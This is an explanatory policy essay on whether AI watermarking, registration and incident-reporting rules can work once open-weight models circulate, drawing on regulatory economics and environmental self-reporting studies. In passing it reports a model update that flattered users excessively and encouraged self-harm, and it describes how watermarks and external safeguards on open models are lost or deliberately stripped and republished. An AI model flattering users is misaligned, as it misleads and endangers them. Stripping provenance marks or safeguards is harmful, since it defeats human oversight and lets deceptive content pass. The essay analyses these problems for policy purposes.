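# Can AI provenance and disclosure rules work when noncompliant actors run open models?

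## Provenance rules, disclosure rules and open models

AI provenance and disclosure rules are laws that require the people who build or run AI systems to give the public or a regulator information about the systems or their output. Provenance is information about where a piece of content came from and how it was altered. Governments designed most of these rules around companies that run their models on their own servers and control the output. But there are many capable models that anyone can download and run on a private machine, with no company in between.

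The rules fall into three kinds. A marking rule requires the company behind an image, text, audio or video generator to put a machine-readable mark in its output, so that platforms and viewers don't mistake synthetic content for real content. A registration rule requires a developer to notify a government office of a model or AI service, so that the regulator knows what exists and whom to hold responsible. An incident-reporting rule requires a developer or operator to tell a regulator when a system has done serious harm, so that others are warned and the firm has a reason to fix the fault.

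Marking has the most recent legal deadline. The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative systems to mark their output, and those who publish deepfakes to add a visible or audible label. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, these duties took effect on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply.

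All three kinds depend on self-reporting, meaning disclosure by the party whose conduct the law regulates. Tax and pollution law do too. Self-reporting can work well, but only when an identifiable party holds the information and has something to lose by withholding it.

### Who controls an open-weight model

A trained model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights people can download and run, or alter, on their own hardware. With a closed model, the company keeps the file and users send requests to the model over the internet. The looser term "open source" usually overstates what the developer of an open-weight model has released. Most such releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety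 organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

A separate program has to load the model file, feed in the request and turn the resulting numbers into words or pixels. Most of what a company adds for safety or traceability is also software outside the file, such as a filter that blocks certain requests, a routine that watermarks each finished picture, or a log of who asked for what. Users cannot change this software when it runs on the company's servers, but on their own computers they choose which program to run, and the filter, watermark and log work only if that program includes them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes such external safeguards as worth releasing alongside a model but trivial for its users to disable.

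Developers also cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then restored the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than 3 million downloads a month, because nobody can reliably stop people from using and sharing copies they already have. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international problem for which prevention alone will not be enough.

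Developers' inability to see how their open models are used matters as much for incident reporting. EU rules require developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents, even when they release the model under an open licence. But Tse and colleagues point out that after release, developers can no longer observe deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace a misuse to its source. A developer who is willing to report incidents may therefore have no information to report.

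Open release is still worthwhile despite these problems. Outsiders can audit an open-weight model, hospitals can run one without sending patient data elsewhere, and speakers of less common languages can adapt one that its developer never tuned for them. A rule that worked by ending open release would lose these benefits.

### Watermarks and signed metadata

A watermark, one of the two main forms of mark, is an imperceptible statistical pattern in the content itself. In a picture, it may consist of tiny changes to the pixels or a pattern hidden in the random noise from which many image generators start. In text, it can be added as a language model draws each next word fragment from a weighted list of candidates. In one common design, the software uses a secret key to split the vocabulary into halves at every step, then makes fragments from one half slightly more likely to be drawn. Readers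 don't notice, but someone with the key can count how many fragments come from the favoured half. In ordinary text about 50 per cent do, so 200 fragments should give a count of around 100, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 140 is nearly six standard deviations too high, which is very unlikely to be chance. The same 70 per cent over only 20 fragments would prove little, so short texts are difficult to watermark.

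The tilting happens in the software that draws the words, so the watermark depends on who runs that software. Developers have therefore tried to build watermarks into the model's weights, so that the pattern appears whatever program the user runs. A watermark's durability is how well it survives changes to the model, and Casper and colleagues report that common modifications can make current versions undetectable.

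Signed metadata is a cryptographically signed record of a file's origin and edits, attached to the file. Image files have long been able to carry unsigned metadata, but anyone can rewrite it. With signed metadata, the signer uses a private key to compute a signature from the record, and anyone can then check whether the record has changed since. An industry consortium, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), maintains the best-known standard. But a signature does not stop anyone from removing the record. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, note that social media platforms often strip metadata from uploads automatically, to save bandwidth and protect privacy.

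The same three researchers measured how many image generators used either form before any EU duty applied. They made at least two pictures with each of 50 widely used systems, then checked the files, the documentation and any available code. Nineteen systems marked their output, though five of those marked only some pictures. Twelve used metadata, five of them following the C2PA standard, and eight used an invisible watermark. Eight out of ten companies that ran their own model in their own product marked its output, compared with three of the 15 websites and apps that put their own brand on a model without saying whose it was.

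The researchers used Hugging Face, a hosting site that offers model weights or source code for download, to test its five most-downloaded open image models with the site's built-in tool. None of the pictures carried a detectable watermark. All five were models from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs, or variants of them, and both firms build watermarking into some of their models. A watermark can therefore be lost between the developer and the picture without anyone trying to remove it.

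### Four kinds of noncompliant actor

From here on, "defector" means an actor who could comply with a disclosure rule but does not, whether or not the law binds them. Defectors have very different motives, and at least four cases need separate treatment for marking.

One defector is the developer who never built in a mark. Some such developers may find marking costly or may not have thought about it. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of prominent open-weight models, including the ten most-downloaded language model families of 2025, and found no mention of techniques for tracing a model, which include watermarks in the weights. They caution that developers could have used such techniques without reporting them. Still, a developer with customers and assets inside the jurisdiction is the easiest defector to deal with, since a fine will usually make it comply.

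Developers may also be outside the jurisdiction. The AI Act formally covers foreign firms that offer systems in the EU. This coverage matters because only three of the 40 websites and apps that Rijsbosch and colleagues found through search engines and an app store listed a provider in an EU country. A large foreign company with European revenue will probably comply, but a small team that posts weights online and sells nothing in Europe has much less reason to.

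Some users lose the watermark through ordinary modification. To improve speed or quality, people compress models to fit on smaller machines, train them further on their own documents, or merge two models into one, and a watermark in the weights may fade as a side effect. Threatening these users achieves little, because many do not know the watermark was there. A more durable watermark would solve the problem without their help.

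Users who remove the mark to deceive are the hardest case, since they know about the rule and gain from breaking it. They need little skill because others can do the technical work. Tse and colleagues describe how one professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the altered version, which ordinary users then download and run. A durable watermark makes the first removal harder, but it doesn't hinder users who download a copy of the model with the watermark already removed.

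| | Fine on developers | Duty on hosting sites | More durable watermark | Penalty for deceptive use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer who never built in a mark | Effective | Effective | No use, as there is nothing to preserve | Does not apply |
| Developer outside the jurisdiction | Weak without local business | Effective where the site is within reach | Only if the developer adopts it | Does not apply |
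| User who loses the mark by ordinary modification | No effect | Only if the user republishes the model | Effective | Does not apply |
| User who removes the mark to deceive | No effect | Can make altered copies harder to find | Raises the effort | Effective if someone identifies the user |

No single type of rule covers every case. A law that only fines developers addresses careless domestic companies but not fraudsters. Registration and incident reporting have the same gap, because a registered developer may comply fully while someone else modifies its model and redistributes it. Under EU guidance, that person takes on a provider's duties only if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

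### How far open models trail closed ones

Open-weight models trail closed ones by a measured gap of only months. If they were much worse, noncompliance would matter less, because a regulator could concentrate on a few large companies and treat the rest as a minor problem.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so open-weight models could be further behind the true frontier.

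How far open models lag behind closed ones also depends on the skill. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported in October 2026 that the top open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Barry's employer, the research group Epoch AI, had put the average lag across all capabilities at four months since January. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that the cyber gap had shrunk from six to ten months through most of 2025 to four to seven months for two recent open models. Tests with public data may make open models look somewhat better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months where the test data were public, but eight to ten where they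 were private.

Even by the longest of these figures, a regulator has less than a year. Hardware is the one real constraint. The largest models need substantial computing power and expertise, so the actors likely to break the rules with them are few and well funded. But this constraint weakens over time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collection includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year.

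The gap may not matter for provenance, because a forged photograph can fool its audience without coming from the best model. Two of the five popular open models that Rijsbosch and colleagues tested were Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which date from 2022. Casper and colleagues list the same 1.x series among the models commonly used for deepfakes, and they report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Copies of these models are already on private disks, and no future marking rule will add a watermark to them.

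### Three tests of a disclosure rule

A rule can "work" in several senses, and much of the disagreement about marking comes from people answering different questions. Three tests separate these questions.

Outsiders can check whether covered actors comply with marking rules by generating content and looking for the mark, as Rijsbosch and colleagues did. Registration is harder to check because someone has to find the unregistered models. Incident reporting is harder still because an incident that a firm hides does not appear in the reports. A rise in reports may therefore mean more incidents or more honest reporting.

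A firm can comply with a disclosure rule without changing how it behaves. Most disclosure mandates rest on the hope that having to publish embarrassing facts will give a firm a reason to improve them, for example by testing a model longer before registering it or repairing the fault behind a reported incident. Marking rules could also improve the behaviour of a company's customers, who might make fewer deceptive pictures if they know that others can trace them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) makes a modest argument of this kind, that watermarks cannot prevent misuse but do make it less anonymous.

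A marking rule can reduce total harm by less than it reduces harm through the services it covers, because some offenders may move to open models. Suppose, for illustration, that AI-assisted fraud does 100 units of damage a year, 70 of them through services that mark their output, and that marking cuts those 70 by 40 per cent, or 28 units. If half of the deterred fraud moves to unmarked open-weight models and does as much harm there, 14 of those units return. This movement of activity from actors or places covered by a rule to those outside it is called displacement. The covered companies could truthfully report a fall of 28 units, although total damage fell by only 14.

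The starting shares matter even more than the displacement. If marked services had accounted for only 10 of the 100 units, eliminating all 10 would still leave 90. If they had accounted for 95, a rule could do a lot of good even if it ignored every open-weight model. A rule can therefore be useful even when some people defect. How useful it is depends on how much of the harm comes from careless or casual people, who use the most convenient tool, and how much from determined people, who will find another.

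## Why firms report on themselves and what keeps the reports honest

A company that reports its own violation gives the regulator evidence against itself. Companies still report chemical spills, unsafe products and fraud. The usual economic explanation is that reporting can lower a company's expected penalty if the regulator might discover the violation anyway and would then punish it more heavily. How well this works depends on the chance of discovery, which may be high for a factory with a smokestack and close to zero for someone running an open-weight model at home.

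### The reporting condition

Kaplow and Shavell (1994) modeled this explanation mathematically in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. The economist Arun Malik worked on the same problem independently in a 1993 article on pollution that varies by chance.

Suppose that a firm has already broken a rule. If it reports the violation, it pays a penalty r for certain. If it stays silent, the regulator catches it with probability p and imposes a fine F; otherwise it pays nothing. The average cost of silence is p × F + (1 − p) × 0, or simply pF. A risk-neutral firm, meaning one that cares only about the average outcome, therefore reports when

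r ≤ pF.

If a firm faces a $1 million fine and a one-in-five chance of getting caught, staying silent costs it $200,000 on average, so it reports if the penalty for reporting is at most $200,000.

The same fine deters an anonymous user much less. Suppose a deceptive picture has a 10% chance of attracting an investigator, who then has a 1% chance of tracing it to its maker. The chance of getting caught is 0.1%, so the user reports only if reporting costs $1,000 or less.

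| Chance of getting caught | Highest penalty at which a violator still reports, with a $1 million fine | Fine needed to raise that figure to $200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $200,000 | $1 million |
| 0.02 | $20,000 | $10 million |
| 0.001 | $1,000 | $200 million |

Kaplow and Shavell cap the fine at what the violator owns, because nobody can collect more than that. This limits how far a legislator can make up for a low chance of detection with a larger fine. A user with $50,000 in savings and a 0.001 chance of getting caught faces an average loss of at most $50, however large the statutory fine is.

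The regulator could instead cut the penalty for people who come forward, which produces reports but doesn't restore deterrence. Before breaking a rule, a person compares the gain with the reduced penalty, r, or the expected fine, pF, whichever is smaller. If the chance of detection is 0.2 and r is $200,000, only violations worth more than $200,000 are profitable. If the chance is 0.001, pF is $1,000, so any violation worth more than that is profitable. People this hard to catch will report only if r is below $1,000, which makes even smaller violations profitable.

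Paying people to report takes this idea further. Peng Sun of Duke University found that the most efficient way to uncover environmental violations was to offer firms rewards that shrink between inspections, according to ESMT Berlin's *How to make firms disclose environmental violations* (2018). Such payments make most sense for accidents such as leaks. Paying people who admit to deliberate deception would reward the deception, and an anonymous user would have to give up anonymity to collect the money.

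Accidents otherwise fit the same condition. A firm that takes precautions may still have a spill, and it then compares r with pF as a deliberate violator would. This matters for AI incidents, since few developers intend them. But r then has to include every consequence of a report, including lawsuits, bad publicity and lost customers, so a developer may still have good reason not to report even if the regulator waives its own penalty.

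Risk-averse firms will pay somewhat more than pF to avoid uncertainty, which raises the threshold. If inspectors miss 30 per cent of the violations in the places they examine, the $200,000 threshold in the example drops to $140,000.

Kaplow and Shavell give three reasons why violators often fail to report themselves in practice. The penalty discount for reporting may be too small, they may know that detection is unlikely, or they may misjudge the risk or not know that they broke a rule. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of a firm that does not realise a chemical it uses is regulated. Someone who compresses a model and unknowingly removes its watermark is in much the same position.

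### Why the regulator has to check the silent

Self-reporting saves the regulator money even if it changes nobody's conduct. Imagine 1,000 plants, of which 200 break a rule, and a regulator that examines one in five at $10,000 each. Without self-reporting, it pays for 200 examinations, or $2 million. If it sets the penalty for reporting at exactly pF, the 200 violators come forward and it examines one in five of the remaining 800, for $1.6 million. The same 200 plants still break the rule, because the average cost of breaking it is the same as before. Every violator can therefore report honestly without violations becoming less common, although early notice of a spill may help officials limit the damage.

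The saving also depends on continuing to examine plants that report no violations. When violations differ in seriousness, Kaplow and Shavell show that the cheapest system that keeps reports honest checks each report with probability (R − r) / (F − r), where r is the penalty for the reported violation, R is the penalty for the most serious violation, and F is the fine for lying, which is the heaviest of the three. If F is $1 million and R is $200,000, the regulator examines 20 per cent of plants that report no violation, 11 per cent of those that admit to a $100,000 violation, and none that admit to the most serious one. Plants that report truthfully pay only the stated penalty.

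Regulators would find it difficult to identify those who fail to report when models are open-weight. A tax office has a list of residents, so it can pick out those who declared no income. A pollution agency can look for factories and check which ones sent in no report. But a model register lists only the models whose developers filed, and no one has a list of the people who downloaded a model and altered it. Examining registered companies more often doesn't make anyone else more likely to be caught.

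Processing reports costs money as well. If the chance of detection is p, an examination costs c and handling a report costs d, self-reporting saves pc on each violator but adds (1 − p)d, because the regulator also has to process violators it would not have caught. For the system to save money, an examination must cost more than four times as much as a report when p is 0.2, and more than 999 times as much when p is 0.001. A duty to report every minor misuse of a local model would probably cost more than it saved, even if people obeyed it.

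How much work self-reporting saves also depends on how the regulator finds violations. When police know a crime has occurred and are looking for the culprit, a confession saves a lot of work because it ends the search. But when officers watch a road for speeding, a driver who admits to speeding in advance saves them almost no work, because they still have to watch everyone else. Marking rules are somewhat like the second case, because a platform looking for synthetic pictures still has to scan every unmarked picture, however many companies mark their output.

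### Silence as bad news

Some firms disclose without any threat of a fine. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate articles published in 1981, explained how an audience's suspicion can force disclosure, an argument usually known as unravelling.

In a simple example, people sell used cars whose inspection scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Sellers may hide the certificate but cannot forge it, and buyers pay in proportion to the score they expect. If nobody shows a certificate, buyers assume an average score of 50. Sellers with scores above 50 would then be underpaid, so they show their certificates. Buyers realise that the sellers still hiding their scores must be between 0 and 50, averaging 25. Now a seller with a 40 does better by showing it, which lowers the average of that group again. This continues until only the owner of the worst car is left, with nothing to gain by hiding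 the score, so everyone discloses without a law requiring it.

The result is sensitive to its assumptions. If showing a certificate costs the equivalent of 10 points of quality, the bottom fifth of sellers, those scoring below 20, stay silent. A seller with a score of exactly 20 would gain 10 points over the silent average of 10, which just covers the cost. Disclosure falls even further when buyers don't know about inspections. Suppose certificates are free to show, but half the buyers have never heard of inspections and assume every silent car is average. A silent seller then receives the average of the 50 these buyers offer and the lower amount suspicious buyers offer, so every seller with a score below about 33 stays silent.

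For a large AI company, the assumptions hold fairly well. Reporters and customers know that it has safety tests and could mark its output, and they can check much of what it publishes. The company wants their good opinion, and people notice when its rivals disclose and it doesn't. This may partly explain why, in the survey by Rijsbosch and colleagues, companies that ran their own image model marked its output far more often than websites and apps that rebranded an unnamed one. Size and technical skill could explain the difference just as well.

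With anonymous users, the argument fails at several points:

- **Verifiable claims.** Viewers can check signed metadata, but not a stranger's bare assurance that a picture is a photograph.
- **Cheap disclosure.** Marking costs almost nothing when the software does it automatically. A user whose software leaves out the mark has to find another tool and learn to use it, usually for no personal benefit.
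- **An audience that knows the information exists.** Car buyers know that every car has a score. Someone looking at an unmarked picture does not know whether there was anything to disclose, since ordinary photographs mostly carry no mark either.

The last of these failures is the most serious. Suspicion works only when failing to disclose separates people with something to hide from everybody else, and on most platforms nearly all ordinary users post without disclosing anything. Even if viewers do become suspicious, an anonymous user can abandon the account.

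### Income that someone else reports

Tax gives the clearest evidence of how much the chance of detection matters, because the tax office receives reports of some income from two sources. An employer reports an employee's wages, and the employee declares them too. But a plumber who takes cash may be the only person who reports the payment.

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) compared the two kinds of income in Denmark, using a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. Auditors thoroughly examined the returns of a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The next year, the researchers randomly assigned letters threatening an audit to people in both groups.

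An earlier version of the study, also titled *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, put the evasion rate at 0.3 per cent for income that a third party had reported and 37 per cent for income that only the taxpayer had reported. Third parties reported 95 per cent of all income. These figures imply an overall evasion rate of about 2 per cent, with almost nine-tenths of the evaded income coming from the 5 per cent that no third party had reported.

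The 37 per cent makes it hard to attribute the 2 per cent to exceptional honesty among Danes. A taxpayer who understates a salary creates a mismatch that the tax office can find by comparing two numbers, so the chance of detection is close to one even without a visit from an auditor. The reporting condition then holds at almost any penalty.

The researchers chose at random whom to audit, but not who earned which kind of income. Part of the gap could therefore come from self-employed people having a different attitude to tax than employees. However, Kleven and colleagues found that earlier audits and letters threatening an audit raised self-reported income but had no effect on income that third parties had already reported. This pattern is consistent with detection driving the difference, since a threat can do little where discovery is already almost certain.

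Third-party reporting works only if the third party sees the activity, keeps a record that identifies the person, and has little reason to help conceal it. A domestic bank usually meets all three conditions, but an offshore account may not be reported at all.

When someone generates pictures through a company's website, the company can see the request and often has a payment record. When someone does the same on a private computer, there is no third party like an employer or bank to report it. The first outsider to see the picture may be the platform where the user posts it, or the victim, and neither may know who made it or with which model. Provenance rules for local users therefore depend on self-reports, the kind of report that Danes falsified most.

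### Auditors whom the polluter pays

A third-party report helps only if the third party is independent. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the High Court set up a system in 1996 that required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visited each plant three times a year, measured the pollution and sent the results to the state regulator. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported too much pollution could expect to lose the client.

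*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. At that price, some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

The researchers worked with the regulator to run a two-year experiment on 473 plants, and changed the arrangement for a randomly chosen half. They assigned these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers returned without warning to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied auditors' pay to accuracy, paying the least accurate quarter 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half 52,500.

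They then compared the auditors' readings with the engineers'. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors under the old arrangement reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit, whereas the engineers found that 59 per cent did. Auditors tended to report figures just below the limit, presumably because a very low reading might look suspicious.

| | Old arrangement | Reformed arrangement |
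|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Extra share of readings within the limit in audits, compared with engineers' checks (all pollutants) | 29 points | 5 points |
| Plants that submitted an audit, first year | 74% | 70% |
| Plants that submitted an audit, second year | 64% | 70% |

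The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. The many audit firms that worked in both groups at once reported more pollution at plants under the reform than at the others. The researchers had therefore given existing auditors less reason to lie, rather than simply recruiting more honest ones.

Plants in the reformed group responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. Duflo and colleagues link this pattern to the regulator reserving its harshest penalties for extreme violations, which gave the worst polluters the most to fear from an honest audit. A few very dirty plants in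 the comparison group also account for part of the estimate. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so it is unclear which part of the reform mattered most. Reported pollution in the reformed group rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, but the timing of that change was not random. The parts probably depended on each other. An auditor could take higher pay and still file false reports if nobody checked them, and even with checks, a reputation for leniency would still be valuable if auditors were not randomly assigned.

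The filing rates in the table are the result most relevant to defectors. The regulator could legally close a plant that submitted no audit and cut off its water and electricity, yet nearly a third of the plants submitted none. Some had shut down or disputed that the rule covered them, while others took the risk. The reform made the audits more truthful but did not lead more plants to submit them.

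These conditions were favourable because the regulator knew where each plant was, could send an engineer to its boiler, and had disconnected the utilities of about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment. An independent auditor could similarly improve the incident records of an AI company that hosts its own model. But when a developer has released the weights, an auditor has no comparable site to visit, because the relevant activity takes place on other people's machines.

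### Comparing reports with measurements

Reports can also be checked for accuracy afterwards if someone else has measured the same thing. The US Toxics Release Inventory requires industrial plants to report their releases of listed chemicals every year, and the government publishes the figures. Anyone studying whether publication makes plants cleaner first has to know whether actual emissions fell when reported emissions did.

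*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared plants' reported air emissions with chemical concentrations measured by US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) monitors. Plants had reported large reductions, but the monitors did not always show similar drops in concentration.

De Marchi and Hamilton also examined the digits in the reports. In many sets of naturally varying numbers, about 30 per cent of the figures begin with a 1 and fewer than 5 per cent with a 9, a pattern known as Benford's law. Numbers that people invent or guess often lack this pattern. Where the first digits of monitor readings became steadily rarer from 1 to 9, the researchers expected the plants' own figures to have a similar pattern, but the figures for lead and nitric acid did not. Both chemicals were heavily regulated, so plants may have had more to lose from reporting accurately.

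Neither test proves that anyone lied. A monitor picks up pollution from traffic and from plants outside the inventory, and the weather affects its readings. Unusual digits can come from careless estimates as easily as from deliberately false ones. But a careless report may mislead a regulator about whether emissions have fallen just as much as a dishonest one.

Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, used the same digit test to study a major change in EPA rules that took effect in 2001. They found that reports of lead emissions had become more accurate, which they describe as a puzzle. The rule change was not a randomised trial like the one in Gujarat, so it gives weaker evidence about which kinds of oversight make reports honest.

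Missing reports may matter less than inaccurate ones if the firms that fail to report are small. When Minnesota officials searched for companies that had not reported their toxic releases, they found many, but these tended to be minor polluters, and adding them barely changed the totals. An inventory can therefore be nearly complete even when many firms don't report, as long as a few large plants produce most of the pollution. AI may not follow this pattern, because one person with a downloaded model can produce many deceptive pictures.

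Air monitors can also miss pollution. Under the US Clean Air Act, many particle monitors ran only once every six days, on a schedule known in advance. In a 2021 article, the economist Eric Zou used satellite measurements to show that air quality in the monitored areas was significantly worse on unmonitored days. The difference came from temporary reductions in pollution on monitored days, especially when pollution was high and an area risked breaking the federal standard. Local governments also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that they helped coordinate the reductions.

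Monitoring one day in six was a poor deterrent because the schedule was predictable. Suppose a polluter is fined $1 million whenever a monitor catches it. If the monitor runs on one randomly chosen day in six, the expected fine for polluting is about $167,000 on any given day. If the polluter knows the schedule, the fine is $1 million on the monitored day and nothing on the other five. The average chance of detection is the same, but a polluter that knows the schedule can avoid every fine by stopping one day in six. The engineers in Gujarat prevented this by arriving unannounced.

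Tests for marks can have the same problem. An inspector who generates pictures on a company's website learns only whether the website marks them, and the company may also offer the model for download without the code that adds the mark. A useful inspection has to cover the versions people run, including altered copies, and the developer should not know its schedule or prompts in advance.

### Companies that volunteer

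Regulators also try to encourage reporting by lowering r. Under its Audit Policy, the EPA reduces penalties for companies that agree to monitor their own compliance systematically and disclose the violations they find. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) studied how this affected facilities under the Clean Air Act and how inspectors treated them afterwards.

Toffel and Short found that, on average, facilities that committed to police themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution and received less attention from inspectors. But when the researchers separated facilities by compliance history, they found strong evidence of both effects only among those with clean records.

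The simplest reading is that self-policing works for competent firms, because a facility with good equipment and trained staff can act on what an internal audit finds, while a badly run one may audit itself and change nothing. Earlier research casts some doubt on whether the typical programme achieves even this. Toffel and Short cite a review of voluntary environmental programmes which concluded that participants improved no more than non-participants.

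Facilities chose whether to join the Audit Policy, and those that joined may already have been improving. For example, a new manager who cares about safety might replace old valves and also sign up to disclose violations. Releases would then fall after the facility joined, even if joining contributed nothing. Comparing participants with similar non-participants can account for recorded differences, such as industry or past violations, but not for a manager's attitude. In Gujarat, the researchers randomly chose which plants faced the reform, so self-selection could not explain the fall in pollution.

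The difference between clean and troubled facilities could mean that only capable firms can make self-policing work, or that firms already on a good path volunteered for sincere reasons while the others wanted lenient treatment. Telling these explanations apart would require offering the programme to a random subset of facilities.

However, selection may help inspectors decide where to go next. Toffel and Short treat disclosure as a signal, an action that reveals what sort of firm is taking it. A signal works only if bad firms would find it too burdensome to imitate. Signing a code of conduct takes almost no effort and reveals little. Admitting violations to the agency that punishes them is riskier, so inspectors can learn something about the firm from it even if the programme does not improve anyone's conduct. They can then spend more of their time at other firms.

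Toffel and Short found that inspectors did roughly this. They gave facilities with clean records what the researchers call an "inspection holiday", but kept scrutinizing those with poor records even after they reported themselves. The reward carries some risk because fewer inspections lower the chance of detection, and a firm that was honest when that chance was 0.2 may not be when it is 0.02. Occasional surprise visits would limit this risk.

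A similar offer to AI developers would probably attract those who already keep good records and test their models carefully. A regulator could use their disclosures to decide which other companies to look at more closely. It would learn much less about people who alter open-weight models and share them under changing names. They have no compliance history to check, and they are not inspected, so relief from inspections would give them no reason to report.

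## When published reports change the behaviour of those who file them

A firm that reports only to a regulator has only the regulator's penalties to fear. If the report is public, customers, investors, neighbours and journalists can also react to it, even when everything in it is legal. Legislators have required public reports on toxic chemicals, tap water, mine accidents and carbon emissions.

### From a published figure to a changed decision

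Suppose a law makes factories publish how much of a toxic solvent they release each year. For releases to fall, each factory has to report, under its own name, a figure that people can compare with other factories' figures or with its own from last year. Someone who can help or hurt the factory then has to read it. A cleaner process has to exist, and the managers have to expect it to cost less than that reader's reaction would. If any of these conditions fails, the law may produce data without reducing releases.

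The managers' choice resembles the reporting condition, with an audience in place of an inspector. If an improvement costs c, the chance that an influential audience notices a bad figure is q, and the firm would then lose L, a risk-neutral firm improves when

c < qL.

A firm that faces a 10 per cent chance of a newspaper story costing it $2 million in lost business will spend up to $200,000 to avoid that risk, but a firm with no customers to lose will spend nothing.

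A duty to publish can also change behaviour when nobody reads the reports, because managers learn from measuring what they have to report. A manager who measures the solvent for the first time may discover a leaking valve that wastes $50,000 of it a year, and will probably fix the valve. A legislator who relies on this effect might achieve much the same by requiring measurement without publication, while one who relies on readers' reactions has to ensure that the reports reach them in a form they understand.

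### The Toxics Release Inventory

The US Toxics Release Inventory is the best-known test of this idea. Congress created it in 1986, after a disaster at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India. It covers plants with at least ten full-time employees that make or use more than a set amount of a listed chemical. Each year, they report how much of the chemical they released to air, water and land, and how much waste they recycled, treated or burned for energy. The list began with about 300 substances and had grown to more than 600 by 1995. The inventory does not limit how much a plant may release.

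Hamilton (1995) found in *Pollution as News* that the first figures, published in 1989, were news to both journalists and investors. The more pollution a firm reported, the more likely newspapers were to write about it. On the day the figures came out, the reporting firms lost an average of $4.1 million in stock-market value, after adjusting for overall market movements.

Reported releases then fell by more than 45 per cent between 1988 and 1994, and by more than half in 22 states, according to Bui (2005) in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*. The decline later slowed. An EPA analysis put releases in 2023 at 3.3 billion pounds, 21 per cent below the level ten years earlier, but Borst (2025), in *EPA*, reported that the total had risen by about 10 per cent since 2021.

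The share prices may not explain the cleaner factories. Nobody tracked toxic releases before 1987, so it is unknown whether they were already falling. The reports may also overstate the improvement, since air monitors did not always show the reductions plants claimed.

Bui looked for other causes in petroleum refineries, which are useful to study because they have few ways to replace a listed chemical with an unlisted one. Between 1988 and 1995, refineries' toxic air releases fell by about 40 per cent, or 42 million pounds, although the industry's output rose. Their toxic water releases rose by more than half, but from such a low level that the increase was under 3 million pounds.

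Much of the improvement seems to have come from rules about other pollutants. Refineries that spent more on controlling ordinary air pollution, such as sulphur oxides, also released fewer toxic chemicals. Toxic air releases also varied with how strictly the local area regulated ordinary pollutants. This is physically plausible because equipment installed for one pollutant often captures others. Refineries in states with numerical targets for toxic reductions were cleaner too. Bui concludes that if the inventory did contribute, it most likely did so by giving state and local governments the data to write stricter rules. The inventory may therefore have worked through these officials, who could compel a refinery to act, rather than through shareholders.

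In the EPA's recent figures, the largest fall in air releases since 2014 came from electric utilities, which released less hydrochloric and sulphuric acid. Coal plants are a major source of both, so the move away from coal, rather than disclosure, probably explains part of the decline.

Bui also found a statistical problem in studies of share prices such as Hamilton's. All the firms' figures came out on the same day, so their share prices were not independent evidence. Suppose the shares of 100 companies each typically move by 2 per cent a day, apart from general market movements. If they move independently, the group's average has a standard error of 0.2 per cent, and an average loss of 0.5 per cent is unlikely to be due to chance. But companies in the same industry tend to have good and bad days together. With a correlation of only 0.1 between them, the standard error is 0.66 per cent,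 and a loss of 0.5 per cent could easily be due to chance.

Bui corrected for this in a sample of about 106 petroleum companies and found almost no significant unusual returns around the publication dates. Hamilton's sample covered many industries, so investors may still have punished polluters outside petroleum, but the share-price evidence is weaker than it first appeared.

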